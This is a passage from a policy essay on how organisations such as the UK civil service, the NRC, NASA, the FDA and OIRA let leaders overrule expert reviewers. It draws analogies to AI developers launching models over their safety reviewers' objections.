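Responsibility for the decision passes to the minister. The people who receive the papers cannot simply cancel a direction, but they can investigate it. A direction also does not make unlawful spending lawful. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the senior official for overseas aid, objected to paying for the Pergau Dam in Malaysia, and the foreign secretary directed him to proceed. The objection later became public, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the spending unlawful.

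Ministers seldom sign directions. Durrant (2021), in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, counted an average of fewer than three a year over the preceding decade, and observed that ministers who receive a warning normally choose another option. If that is right, most of the benefit comes from cases in which no official had to request a direction. The National Audit Office (2016), in *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money*, also said that the threat of a direction can prevent poor decisions, but found no way to tell how systematically it does so.

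The auditors were more worried about officials who stay silent. Officials seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because doing so can damage their careers. They never requested a direction for the NHS's National Programme for IT, which ran from 2002 to 2011 despite clear doubts about its value. So a small number of directions may mean either that ministers listen to objections or that officials don't raise them.

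A direction also does not stop a bad project. Prospect noted that ministers issued them for two notoriously wasteful ones, the charity Kids Company and a London garden bridge that was never built. The civil service guide *Ministerial Directions* recounts that in 2022 the Home Office's permanent secretary objected that there was not enough evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter others. The home secretary signed a direction. Courts then blocked the flights, and a new government cancelled the scheme in 2024 before anyone had been forced to go. The deterrent effect was therefore never properly tested, but anyone can look up the record and see that the home secretary was warned and went ahead.

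In Northern Ireland, after the minister signs, the finance minister or the whole power-sharing cabinet must also agree before the official may act. Overrides have not been rare there, though. The Northern Ireland Audit Office counted 105 directions between 1998 and October 2022, compared with 82 at Westminster, five in Scotland and one in Wales. Pandemic spending accounts for 51 of the 105. The auditors recommended that officials find out why the total was so high. One possibility is that ministers feel signing is less risky when someone else must also agree, especially if that person is a political colleague.

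Some directions involve no disagreement. In April 2025 the owners of British Steel intended to close its blast furnaces, which are hard or impossible to restart once they cool. Gareth Davies, the business department's permanent secretary, agreed with the plan to take control of the site but had no time to gather the evidence. In the letter *British Steel*, he wrote that he was not calling the plan unfeasible or poor value, but that "we do not have the necessary evidence". The minister signed the direction the same day, and the department published both letters on 29 April (Markson, 2025, *British Steel*).

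An AI developer could use the same procedure when a launch date arrives before the tests are finished. The reviewers would list what they had not been able to check, but would not have to predict a disaster. The chief executive would then sign the decision to launch without those checks.

### Differing professional opinions at the US nuclear regulator

British officials have to ask for an order, but any employee or contractor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can demand an answer. According to NRC (2023), employees who disagree with an agency position first talk to their supervisors. They can then file a "non-concurrence" if the position is still a draft, or a differing professional opinion if the agency has adopted it.

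A panel of employees who know the subject then reviews the objection, and the person who filed it has a say in how the panel is formed. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and must explain the decision to the employee. The employee can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves. The rules forbid reprisals, and managers are supposed to consider rewarding people whose dissent proves valuable.

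Few people use the differing professional opinion process. NRC (2014) counted 28 such opinions since 2004 and 24 decisions. In a staff survey, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use the process. The agency found this encouraging, but it is less so if those employees are the ones with the most serious objections. These figures don't show how often the dissenters won or whether reactors became safer.

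The main weakness has been speed. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), written by a critic of the agency, describes what happened after one of two emergency generators exploded at a Palo Verde reactor. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the agency agreed, and staff filed formal objections. The agency's later target for deciding such objections was 135 business days, or about 27 weeks, so a decision at that pace would come long after the 62 days had ended.

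Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days in March 2026. Non-concurrences, which used to take 59 business days, now have a target of 11 to 15. Staff rank each objection by its importance for safety, check whether the agency has already dealt with it, and work on nothing else until they finish. Two trial cases averaged 7.5 days.

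The agency's operations chief, Mike King, told Nuclear News that many of the objections were "not all that safety significant" and that the reviews would be as thorough as before, but two trials can't establish that. A faster process would have been far more useful at Palo Verde, but much now depends on the initial ranking, because a mistake there could send a serious objection to the fastest review.

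### NASA after Columbia

In 2003, the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia recommended an independent engineering authority, separate from the shuttle programme, that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety, and crew health. Their reporting lines and funding are separate from those of the managers who have to meet a project's budget and schedule.

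If a risk to people remains, the technical authority must agree that it is acceptable, the project's manager must formally accept it, and the people who will bear it, such as the crew, must consent. Users of an AI model, let alone bystanders, have no equivalent way to consent.

Anyone on a NASA project who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. In a dissent, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. Writing down the agreed facts together is a good discipline, and nobody produced such a document the night before the Challenger launch.

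In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, declined to recommend launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank, as it had on Columbia. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained why in public. He said he accepted a risk to the vehicle but not to the crew, who could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, for much the same reason. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

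One safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right, but he gave a specific reason, which others could examine, why the failure the engineers feared need not kill anyone. He did not dispute their view of the foam or hide their objection.

The system depends on somebody noticing there is something to dispute. In July 2013, water leaked into astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet during a spacewalk and nearly drowned him. Water had appeared in the same helmet a week earlier, and the team had blamed a drink bag. NASA's investigators found that flight controllers were reluctant to open a formal anomaly report because they thought the process took too much work.

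### Two drug approvals at the FDA

Drug approval at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the closest parallel to a product launch, because managers there sometimes approve a drug that their own reviewers would reject. Reviewers record their conclusions in writing, and a manager who disagrees writes a memo explaining why. If the drug or biologics centre cannot resolve the disagreement internally, an employee can appeal to the commissioner's office. The chief scientist can convene a board to review the dispute, and the commissioner makes the final decision.

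Eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, went through all of these steps in 2016. The disease destroys boys' muscles because they lack the protein dystrophin. The main trial had only twelve patients, and the drug raised dystrophin to about 1% of the normal level or less. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, decided to approve the drug anyway because she judged that even a small increase was reasonably likely to help.

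Ellis Unger, a senior official under Woodcock, appealed and warned that the drug might be a "scientifically elegant placebo". The drug stayed off the market during the appeal. The review board, led by the acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, criticised the case for approval. The commissioner, Robert Califf, nevertheless deferred to Woodcock's judgement, and the FDA approved the drug that September.

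European regulators refused eteplirsen in 2018. The FDA had approved it on condition that the manufacturer, Sarepta, run a further trial, due to finish in 2020, but Sarepta only began the trial that year. In November 2025 a trial of two sister drugs, which the FDA had approved on similar evidence, missed its main goal. This suggests that the reviewers' doubts were reasonable, though it does not prove that eteplirsen doesn't work.

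Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease from the same company, shows what can happen without an independent appeal. In June 2023 Peter Marks, who ran the biologics centre, overruled reviewers and approved it for boys aged four and five. That autumn a larger trial missed its main goal. In June 2024 Marks overruled both the reviewers and two senior officials to extend the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. He gave his reasons in memos, and in 2024 relied partly on secondary measures from the trial, such as how quickly boys could stand up. No board like Borio's examined either decision before it took effect.

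In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. Sarepta paused shipments in July at the FDA's request and resumed them for boys who could walk. In November the FDA added its strongest warning and withdrew the approval for patients who could not walk.

The deaths occurred in the group that Marks had added over his reviewers' objections. Those objections were mainly about whether the therapy worked, not about liver failure, so it would be unfair to say that the reviewers had predicted the deaths. But weak evidence of benefit still matters when a serious harm appears, because there is less benefit to weigh against the harm.

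Both drugs reached patients even though there were written reasons and a named decision-maker, so the first three conditions are not enough to stop a determined leader. The eteplirsen decision also met the fourth condition, an appeal, but the appeal changed nothing because the commissioner considered whether to respect Woodcock's judgement rather than making his own. An appeal decided that way is likely to confirm most overrides.

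### A rule for the invented release

In the hypothetical release, the reviewers put the chance of failure at 2% and the leaders put it at 0.5%. A rule based on the middle view would require the chief executive to show in writing why the chance of failure is below the break-even point of 1%.

The chief executive would have to justify the lower figure. Suppose the reviewers got 2% by multiplying a 10% chance that attackers get past the safeguards by a 20% chance that they then cause the harm before anyone stops them. The chief executive might accept the 10% but argue that new monitoring has reduced the 20% to 5%, for a total of 0.5%. Testers could check this claim by staging attacks and seeing how many the monitors catch in time. If they concluded that the 5% should be 12%, the total would be 1.2% and the company would have to hold the model back.

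Sometimes no test will settle the matter. A person hearing the appeal could then give the reviewers' estimate a weight of *w* and the leaders' a weight of 1 − *w*, for a combined chance, in per cent, of

2*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 + 1.5*w*.

The combined estimate is below 1% only if *w*, the weight on the reviewers' estimate, is less than one third. Weighting the two estimates equally gives 1.25%, which is too high, so the chief executive has to persuade the listener to trust the leaders' estimate more than twice as much as the reviewers'. That seems reasonable to ask of the side that gains from launching.

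A chief executive who accepts the 2% would instead have to show that the model's benefits raise the break-even point above it.

The person hearing the appeal should have no stake in the launch, such as a bonus or shareholding that depends on it, and preferably should not be someone the chief executive can replace. Unlike Califf, they should decide for themselves whether the chance is below 1%. The release should wait until they decide. In the earlier example, the developer lost 0.1 from a month's delay, so it would lose about 0.025 from a week's. If the reviewers are right, the release would do a net harm of 1. A week's delay is therefore worthwhile if the appeal has more than a 1 in 40 chance of stopping such a release, ignoring the chance that it stops a good one.

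### Internal audit, risk committees and protected dissent

Several proposals from AI governance researchers would help enforce a rule like this. Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that developers should have auditors who are independent of senior management and report to the board. These auditors would check whether the company's risk management works, rather than judge whether a model is safe.

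Internal auditors are the third of three "lines of defence" that banks and other large companies use. Product teams manage the risks of their own work, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and auditors check both. At an AI developer, the auditors could compare each release with the reviewers' advice and look for unrecorded overrides. That would help with the British problem of officials who never request a direction, since the record would no longer depend on a reviewer being brave enough to ask for it.

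*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey of 51 experts on 50 practices for leading developers, including internal audit, a chief risk officer and a board risk committee. A risk committee is a natural place to send an appeal if its members are independent enough. Auditors are a poor choice because they would later have to check their own decision.

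Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protected dissent in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and a promise that companies would not retaliate against people who went public if other channels failed. Anonymity works less well for an appeal than for a warning, because the person hearing the appeal will usually want to question the reviewer, and in a small team everyone may guess who objected.

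### Paperwork, lawsuits and delay

Meeting the conditions may become routine. In 2017 British officials were told to seek ministerial directions for Brexit spending if they were unsure of their legal authority, as Johnstone (2017) reported in *Perm secs told to seek ministerial directions to provide ‘statutory cover’*. Ministers issued 19 directions in 2020, 14 of them connected with the pandemic, and Durrant warned that each might get less scrutiny as the number grew.

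Reasons can also become perfunctory. In February 2026 the prime minister approved the departure terms of the outgoing head of the civil service over an official's concerns about propriety and value for money. Starmer (2026) gave his own reasoning in one sentence, writing that he was "satisfied that the public interest is met in this regard". A board would learn almost nothing from a sentence like that about an AI model. The requirement to show that the chance of failure is below a stated figure is meant to prevent such perfunctory reasons.

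Rubber-stamping is worst where people have to approve everything. HM Treasury's *Office for Value for Money* (2025) found that the Cabinet Office had approved all 246 requests it received in 2024 to hire contractors at more than £1,000 a day. Departments also had so many layers of approval that it was hard to tell who had made a decision. An override rule avoids much of this because it applies only when reviewers object. If a developer's chief executive were signing an override every month, the board should ask whether the reviewers or the chief executive had the wrong threshold.

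Written dissent also creates legal risk, so company lawyers may encourage reviewers to raise concerns by phone, or to write "some uncertainty remains" instead of a figure such as 2%. Lawmakers could protect such documents from use in lawsuits, as US law already does for the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board. But leaders would then have less to fear from signing an override, because nobody could use it against them in court. It might be better to protect only the reviewers' assessment and allow the leader's reply to be used in court. The company should also treat a missing record as a breach in itself, so that people can't reduce their risk by leaving concerns unwritten.

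Much of the material would have to stay confidential, since a detailed objection may explain how to misuse the model. Britain allows confidential directions. When an MP asked whether ministers had issued any since July 2024, Murray (2026) replied in *Ministerial Powers* that the government does not publish that information. If a developer's overrides were secret, oversight would depend entirely on whoever receives the copy.

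How long an override takes depends mostly on the appeal. Ministers have signed directions within a day, as with British Steel, so writing and signing an override need not delay a launch for long. Reviews by several bodies in turn can take much longer. Decisions on HS2, a British high-speed railway, could take up to nine months with few material changes, according to HM Treasury. A developer could limit the delay by sending the appeal to one body with a fixed deadline. If the body misses the deadline and the feared harm is irreversible, the release should stay on hold, provided the body must explain publicly why it is late.

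## What OIRA review changes, and whether it coordinates

The case for letting leaders overrule specialists assumes that someone at the centre can see what each specialist misses. OIRA has tested that assumption for longer than any AI developer has existed. Its small staff reads hundreds of draft rules a year from agencies that employ far more scientists and engineers. Its review nearly always changes the rules, but it is much harder to establish whether the changes improve them.

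### From a draft to a published rule

Presidents had agencies' rules reviewed before OIRA existed, but those reviews constrained agencies less. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*, a review group under President Carter commented on some major proposals during the ordinary public comment period and put its comments on the public record, along with any dissents from its members. The agency could proceed despite the comments. President Reagan's 1981 order moved the review to before publication, let OIRA hold a rule until the agency had answered its concerns, and did not require anyone to disclose OIRA's comments. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, recalls that outsiders could hardly tell which rules were under review, let alone how OIRA had changed them.

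*Executive Order 12866* (Clinton, 1993) kept the review before publication but added deadlines and disclosure. It is still the basis of the procedure.

Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants to limit a chemical in drinking water. It puts the planned rule on a list for OIRA and marks whether it considers the rule "significant". OIRA has ten working days to disagree. A rule is significant if it may:

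- affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm the economy, the environment, public health, or state and local governments
- conflict with what another agency is doing
- materially change the budget for benefits, grants, user fees or loans
- raise new legal or policy issues

The last category is elastic, so OIRA has a good deal of choice about what it reviews.

For a significant rule, EPA sends OIRA the draft, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. If the rule falls in the first category, EPA must also analyse the main alternatives and explain why its choice is better. OIRA then has 90 days to review the rule, or 45 if it has already reviewed the material and nothing important has changed. For early steps, such as a notice asking the public for information, it has ten working days.

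The budget director can extend the review once, by up to 30 days. The order also allows an extension "at the request of the agency head" without specifying its length. The Center for Progressive Reform reads the two clauses together as allowing a 30-day extension that both sides must agree to. One could also read the second clause as allowing an extension without limit.

OIRA's desk officer for the agency circulates the draft to other parts of the government. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, Clark (2025), then OIRA's acting head, lists other agencies, White House policy councils and legal offices among the possible readers. The Department of Agriculture might comment on the limit's effects on farms, and the Department of Energy on its effects on power plants. OIRA passes the comments to EPA, which answers them and usually revises the draft.

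OIRA ends its review by clearing the proposed rule, with or without changes, or returning it with a letter explaining why, unless EPA withdraws it first. If OIRA clears it, EPA publishes the proposal, collects public comments, writes a final version and sends that to OIRA as well.

### Who prevails in a disagreement

If OIRA's administrator and the head of EPA cannot agree, the President decides, or the Vice President does at the President's request. Only the budget director, the head of the agency that wrote the rule, or the head of another agency with a significant interest in it can start this process. The Vice President has 60 days to consult the White House's advisers and develop a recommendation.

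An EPA toxicologist who thinks OIRA is wrong cannot appeal to the President. The toxicologist has to persuade the head of EPA, who then decides whether one chemical is worth the President's time.

OIRA cannot veto a rule, because the President can set its decision aside. On paper, it cannot block a rule by delaying either, because the agency may publish the rule if the time limit passes and OIRA has not returned it. This default, set under Clinton, favours the agency, where the specialists work. At an AI company, a launch date that holds regardless of review favours the leaders.

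In practice, relying on this would be risky for an agency. OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which also reviews the agency's budget request. No court would enforce the time limit, because the order creates no rights that anyone can sue over. Clark's guidance is also stricter than the order's text, since it allows an agency to publish a significant rule only after OIRA finishes its review.

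### What the public can find out

After publishing a rule, the agency must identify the substantive changes made since the draft it sent to OIRA, and which of them OIRA suggested. OIRA must release the documents it exchanged with the agency and keep a public log of the rules under review and of its contacts with people outside the government.

The disclosure rules have two gaps, however. OIRA sometimes reads a draft before the agency formally submits it, and a comparison that starts from the submitted draft misses any earlier changes. Agencies also don't have to disclose where OIRA's suggestions came from. If the Department of Energy asks for a weaker limit and OIRA passes the request on, the agency writing the rule has to disclose the change only as OIRA's suggestion.

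Clark's guidance may widen this second gap. Agencies have sometimes commented publicly on one another's proposals, as anyone can. Clark expects agencies to send most of these comments through OIRA instead, and he recommends marking the ones sent that way as deliberative, a label the government uses for material it wants to keep confidential. An objection that Carter's reviewers would have put on the public record may now reach only OIRA and the agency that wrote the rule.

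### Review of the independent agencies

Congress set up some agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, to be largely independent of the President, and until February 2025 they did not have to send their rules to OIRA. President Trump ended that exemption with an order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), in which he objected that these agencies exercise substantial power "without sufficient accountability to the President". The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy decisions but covers its supervision of banks.

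Beyond OIRA review, the order makes the legal opinions of the President and the attorney general binding on the agencies' staff. It also has the budget director set performance standards for the agencies' heads and adjust how the agencies spend their money.

Insurance Journal (2025) counted at least 20 boards, commissions and agencies covered by the new order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is one of them, so a reactor safety rule that has been through the commission's own dissent process may now also need clearance from OIRA, a generalist office. In May 2025 OIRA finished its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*.

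OIRA had 111 reviews pending in early January 2026. A later government list, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, showed 170, the latest of them received on 13 November. The rules received that day included bank capital rules from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another newly covered agency. The increase may partly reflect OIRA's wider workload, so it does not necessarily mean that reviews have slowed. OIRA now covers more agencies, and The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* reports that it has announced an agenda to eliminate 702 rules by the end of the 2026 fiscal year.

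Supporters of the change already see benefits. In *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, Owens, writing for Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for less regulation, credits two independent agencies with cutting regulatory costs by $4.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. He also argues that consistent procedures make regulation more certain and transparent. But the $4.6 billion counts only savings, and whether the public gained also depends on what the old rules had been preventing.

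### Almost every rule changes

Ballotpedia has compiled OIRA's published results since 2017. The table gives the last five full years. The rows do not quite add up to the totals, mainly because OIRA separately counts some rules with a deadline set by law or by a court.

| Year | Reviews completed | Cleared unchanged | Cleared with changes | Withdrawn | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 502 | 25 | 383 | 90 | 0 |
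| 2022 | 485 | 40 | 415 | 24 | 0 |
| 2023 | 575 | 36 | 506 | 21 | 0 |
| 2024 | 554 | 24 | 486 | 16 | 0 |
| 2025 | 450 | 23 | 325 | 86 | 0 |

Most of the withdrawals in 2021 and 2025 happened because the presidency changed hands. Agencies withdrew 67 drafts in January 2021 and 71 in January 2025, when the new presidents took office. The pattern was back to normal by the following January, when OIRA completed 52 reviews, 45 of them with changes.

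OIRA returned none of the roughly 4,300 drafts whose review ended between 2017 and 2025, but this understates its power to refuse them. An agency that expects a return can revise the draft or withdraw it first, and Clark describes return letters as a last resort for when talks inside the government have failed. The published outcome does not show whether an agency withdrew a rule because it had second thoughts or because OIRA told it to.

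Changes, by contrast, are so common that counting them tells us little. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, the Center for Progressive Reform found that OIRA had changed up to 84% of health and safety rules. About 84% of all reviews completed from 2017 to 2025 also ended in changes, so the Center's figure doesn't by itself show that OIRA singles out rules meant to protect people. Cato objects that a "changed" rule may have lost an entire provision or only had a technical detail corrected, and this objection applies equally to the figures in the table.

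### What the auditors found when they read the drafts

Someone has to compare the drafts to tell important changes from trivial ones. GAO, Congress's auditor, did this in *Rulemaking* (2003). Between July 2001 and June 2002, agencies had changed or withdrawn about 400 draft rules, or had them returned. GAO studied the 85 from the nine health, safety and environmental agencies that had at least five each. Its staff examined the files at OIRA and the agencies and interviewed officials.

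GAO counted OIRA's effect as significant if its suggestions altered a rule's scope, impact, or costs and benefits, or if OIRA returned the rule or asked the agency to withdraw it. By this standard, OIRA had significantly affected 25 of the 85 rules, or 29%. GAO rounded this up to "about one-third" in a chapter heading, and the Congressional Research Service later reported it as "more than a third", which is too high.

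The true share for all rules could be higher or lower than 29%. GAO left out drafts that OIRA had cleared unchanged, which would lower the figure, and changes that OIRA had obtained before the formal submission, which would raise it.

According to the Congressional Research Service, OIRA most often suggested changing the preamble, where an agency explains a rule and its reasons. Such a change doesn't alter the legal requirements, but it can replace the specialists' explanation of their own evidence with someone else's.

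The 25 significant cases were more consequential. They included rules on tyre-pressure monitors in cars, aircraft repair stations and the intake of cooling water. Many of OIRA's interventions seemed to come from a concern about cost, and nearly all of them affected the rule's costs and benefits or the agency's estimates of them. EPA's rules were the most likely to change significantly, while almost all the returned rules came from the Department of Transportation. A rule's size made surprisingly little difference, since OIRA was only slightly more likely to have a significant effect on the economically significant ones. (Outside parties had contacted OIRA about 11 of the 25, but GAO could not tell whether this had influenced it.)

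GAO also checked whether the 85 files met the order's disclosure requirements. Between 45% and 62% had clear and complete documentation, depending on the requirement. This was an improvement on a 1998 audit, in which about a quarter of 122 rules had complete records, but readers still could not reconstruct the review of a large share of rules.

Informal review was a more basic problem. OIRA told GAO that it could have its greatest influence before an agency formally submitted a draft. But it maintained that agencies had to document only changes made during formal review, which was sometimes very brief. GAO recommended that agencies record the changes OIRA made during both informal and formal review. OMB disagreed with most of GAO's recommendations, saying GAO had not shown a need for more transparency.

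The audit remains useful because GAO examined how the changes affected the rules, though it did not judge whether the changes were right. If OIRA persuaded an agency to choose a cheaper tyre-pressure monitor, for example, GAO would count the effect as significant whether the device worked just as well or missed half of all flat tyres.

### The same pattern under Bush and Obama

Kagan's defence of central control depends on the President. If OIRA carries out the wishes of an elected leader, its changes should look different when voters choose a different one. The political scientists Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee tested this with nearly 1,500 final rules that OIRA had reviewed under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, as described in The Regulatory Review's *Does Presidential Ideology Influence OIRA Review?*

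They measured how much the rules changed during review and classified the agencies as liberal, conservative or neither, using one rating by academic experts and another by senior federal officials. They then compared two theories. If OIRA restrains extremes, rules from both the most liberal and the most conservative agencies should change a lot. If it enforces the President's politics, rules from liberal agencies should change more under Bush, and rules from conservative agencies more under Obama.

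Neither theory fitted well. Rules from the more liberal agencies changed more often and more heavily under both presidents. To see whether a rule's importance mattered, Haeder and Yackee also looked separately at 115 controversial rules, those that attracted lobbying during the final review. They suggest that OIRA is usually a deregulatory force whoever is president, but acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether anyone intended this.

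The stable pattern is good evidence against the idea that OIRA simply passes on the President's preferences. It is weaker evidence of deregulation, because the amount of change does not show its direction. Liberal agencies may write longer, more technical rules that affect more of the other agencies, and even neutral reviewers would then find more to change. The study also covers only final rules, so it leaves out drafts that agencies withdrew. Presidents can also steer agencies in ways that a comparison of drafts would not detect, such as Clinton's public orders, which Kagan admired.

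### Do the estimates of costs and benefits improve?

OIRA's reviewers specialize in analyzing costs and benefits, so the effect of their work should be easiest to see in the estimates. Cato's researchers compared the estimated cost of 160 final rules from 2012 and 2013 with the estimates in the original proposals. OIRA had reviewed 111 of the rules. The other 49 came from independent agencies, which at the time reviewed their own rules.

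Between the proposed and final versions, the cost estimate rose for 74 rules, fell for 46 and stayed the same for 40. The increases totaled $35.6 billion and the decreases $13.7 billion, for an average net increase of about $137 million per rule. A few rules with very large increases account for much of this.

These figures are some evidence against the view that review reliably makes rules cheaper, but they do not isolate OIRA's effect. OIRA saw most of the proposals before the agencies published them, so the first estimates for those rules already include its earlier changes. The agency also hears from the public and updates its data between the two versions. As Cato points out, a higher estimate may mean that the rule became stricter, that the analysis became more complete, or only that the agency added a calculation it had left out.

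Judging whether review improved a cost estimate requires comparing the estimate with what the rule eventually cost. Suppose an agency raises its estimate from $100 million to $130 million after review. If the rule ends up costing $150 million, the review reduced the error from $50 million to $20 million. If it costs $110 million, the same increase doubled the error from $10 million to $20 million. Cato measured only the change in estimates, and GAO recorded that OIRA had affected agencies' estimates without checking whether the original or revised versions were more accurate.

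A small improvement can justify the wait if the rule will be in force for years. OIRA's reviews typically take about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. Suppose a rule prevents 60 deaths a year and will expire on a fixed date ten years from now. Delaying it for a review would allow 12 or 13 deaths that the rule would have prevented. To make up for them, the review would have to make the rule about 2% more effective for the rest of the ten years. If the rule were due to expire after six months, the review would have to make it 71% more effective.

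On these figures, OIRA's review of a long-lasting rule needs to achieve very little to be worthwhile, and it seems plausible that it often achieves that much. But this is a guess based on how little is needed. None of the studies that measure what OIRA changes also measures whether the public ended up safer or richer.

### Sunstein's account from the inside

The best evidence for a benefit comes from Sunstein, who watched the process. In *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs*, he argues that most people misunderstand where OIRA's comments come from and why rules get stuck. In his experience, OIRA mainly gathers information scattered around the government, and long delays usually occur because another department has raised a concern that nobody has resolved. The whole government may agree that a rule is a good idea while specialists are still working out one provision.

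The concerns Sunstein describes are often narrow. The Justice Department may doubt that a provision is legal, the trade representative may see a conflict with a treaty partner, or the Department of Energy may expect trouble for the electricity supply. Career officials with technical knowledge do much of this work. Sunstein writes that costs and benefits get close attention for the most expensive rules but are not usually the main issue. He also thinks it matters to catch mistakes at the proposal stage, because companies may start to change their behaviour as soon as they expect a rule to pass.

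If he is right, much of what the studies count as OIRA's influence is one group of specialists correcting another. An energy expert who points out that EPA's rule would close a power station gives EPA's toxicologists a fact they did not have, without overruling them about the chemical. Breyer wanted this kind of coordination, and it is a far better argument for central review than the claim that generalists have sounder judgement.

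GAO's findings fit only part of this account. The frequent changes to explanatory text are consistent with most reviews being technical, but in the 25 cases where OIRA made a significant difference, GAO often found a concern about cost. The typical review may be technical even if the important disputes are about money. The mismatch may also reflect changes in OIRA's approach, since Sunstein took office about seven years after the period GAO examined, under a different president. The Congressional Research Service describes OIRA as a "counselor" to agencies under Clinton and a "gatekeeper" under Reagan and both Bushes.

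Critics object more broadly that OIRA is not a neutral intermediary. The Center for Progressive Reform complains that OIRA displaces the officials whom Congress put in charge and applies a cost-benefit test even where the law calls for a different one. On this view, OIRA could pass on every department's comments faithfully and still do harm, because it also decides which comments an agency has to satisfy before its rule can go ahead. Haeder and Yackee's results are consistent with such a bias, but also with Sunstein's account of career staff doing much the same work under every president.

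Sunstein concedes that his account is impressionistic and covers only September 2009 to August 2012, although OIRA's staff and former administrators told him that other administrations had worked in broadly the same way. Researchers cannot check his claim from the public records, because the disclosure rules do not require anyone to separate changes that began with another department from those that began with OIRA itself.

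OIRA's recent practice doesn't entirely fit his description. In an October 2025 memo, it set a normal limit of 28 days for reviewing proposals that remove regulations, and 14 days for repeals of rules it considers plainly unlawful, according to Ballotpedia's *OIRA issues new memo on deregulation* (2025). It can take longer on technically complex cases, and rules that add regulation kept the 90-day limit. Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* adds that OIRA now presumes deregulatory actions to be exempt from certain consultation and analysis requirements. OIRA also complained in the memo that agencies were not "fully maximizing their energy" in carrying out the President's orders, according to Bogardus's *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* (2025).

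Removing a limit on a pollutant affects farms, power stations and hospitals just as adding one does, and the departments that know about them need as long to work out the consequences. Some repeals surely raise fewer questions, and shorter deadlines are reasonable for those. But if OIRA's main purpose were to collect what departments know, the time it allowed would depend on how complicated a rule was, not on whether it added or removed a burden.

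## Whether OIRA review weakens agency expertise

OIRA review could damage the agency expertise it relies on, even if it improves many rules. OIRA may rewrite scientists' conclusions, and scientists may stop proposing rules they expect it to block. The power to delay a rule may also mainly benefit whoever has the best access to the White House. There is strong evidence that OIRA alters scientific text and has held some rules for years, but surprisingly little evidence that agencies propose fewer rules because of it.

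### Edits to the science

Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, studied OIRA's role in EPA's air quality standards, which limit pollutants such as ozone, lead and nitrogen dioxide. Outside scientists check EPA's work on these standards at every stage, but OIRA's formal review comes after the scientists have finished. In *A Place for Agency Expertise*, she describes using the public record to compare drafts from before and after OIRA's review and to count the exchanges between OIRA and EPA.

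OIRA typically made dozens of changes to a rule, most of them technical. During review, the number of air monitors required by the nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide rules fell by about 20%. Having fewer monitors saves money but leaves less data for judging whether a city meets the standard. EPA and OIRA had more than 110 documented exchanges about the lead rule, but EPA kept no record of what changed in it. Nearly half of the two offices' communications on the air standards took place outside the formal review period.

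Wagner's study is good evidence that OIRA gets deeply involved in technical material, but it doesn't establish that the science got worse. Some of the changes may have come from specialists in other departments, as Sunstein argues.

Some of OIRA's edits may have been improvements. In a health assessment of a group of flame retardants, EPA scientists discussed whether the chemicals build up differently with age. OIRA staff added that the sample was "very small" and did not support firm conclusions. A good peer reviewer might have made the same comment, but would not normally have inserted it into the text as if the scientists had written it.

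OIRA's scientific competence is open to question. Under George W. Bush, its administrator John Graham hired specialists in toxicology, epidemiology and engineering, but under Sunstein it generally had only two scientists. In 2006 OIRA proposed government-wide standards for assessing risks. A National Academy of Sciences panel called the proposal "fundamentally flawed", and OIRA withdrew it.

Edits that make a weaker policy look scientifically sound are more worrying. In 2013 EPA sent OIRA five options for limiting toxic wastewater from coal-fired power plants and said it preferred two fairly strict ones. According to a 2014 ProPublica investigation, the draft came back with three weaker options added, and the stricter of EPA's two favourites was no longer a preferred choice. The revisions also removed a finding that ponds were almost never the best available technology for storing the most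 toxic ash. OIRA gave no reason. If leaders thought the alternatives to ponds cost too much, they could have said so and kept the finding.

The formaldehyde rule changed in a similar way. EPA had estimated benefits of $91 million to $278 million, mostly from less childhood asthma. During OIRA's review, asthma was dropped from the dollar estimate, which removed more than 80% of the total and left at most about $18 million to $56 million. The cost to industry stayed the same. The only explanation in the revised draft was that EPA had "later concluded" that it knew too little about the link with asthma to value it. That may have been an honest scientific judgement, but ProPublica could not establish who had challenged the original estimate or on what grounds.

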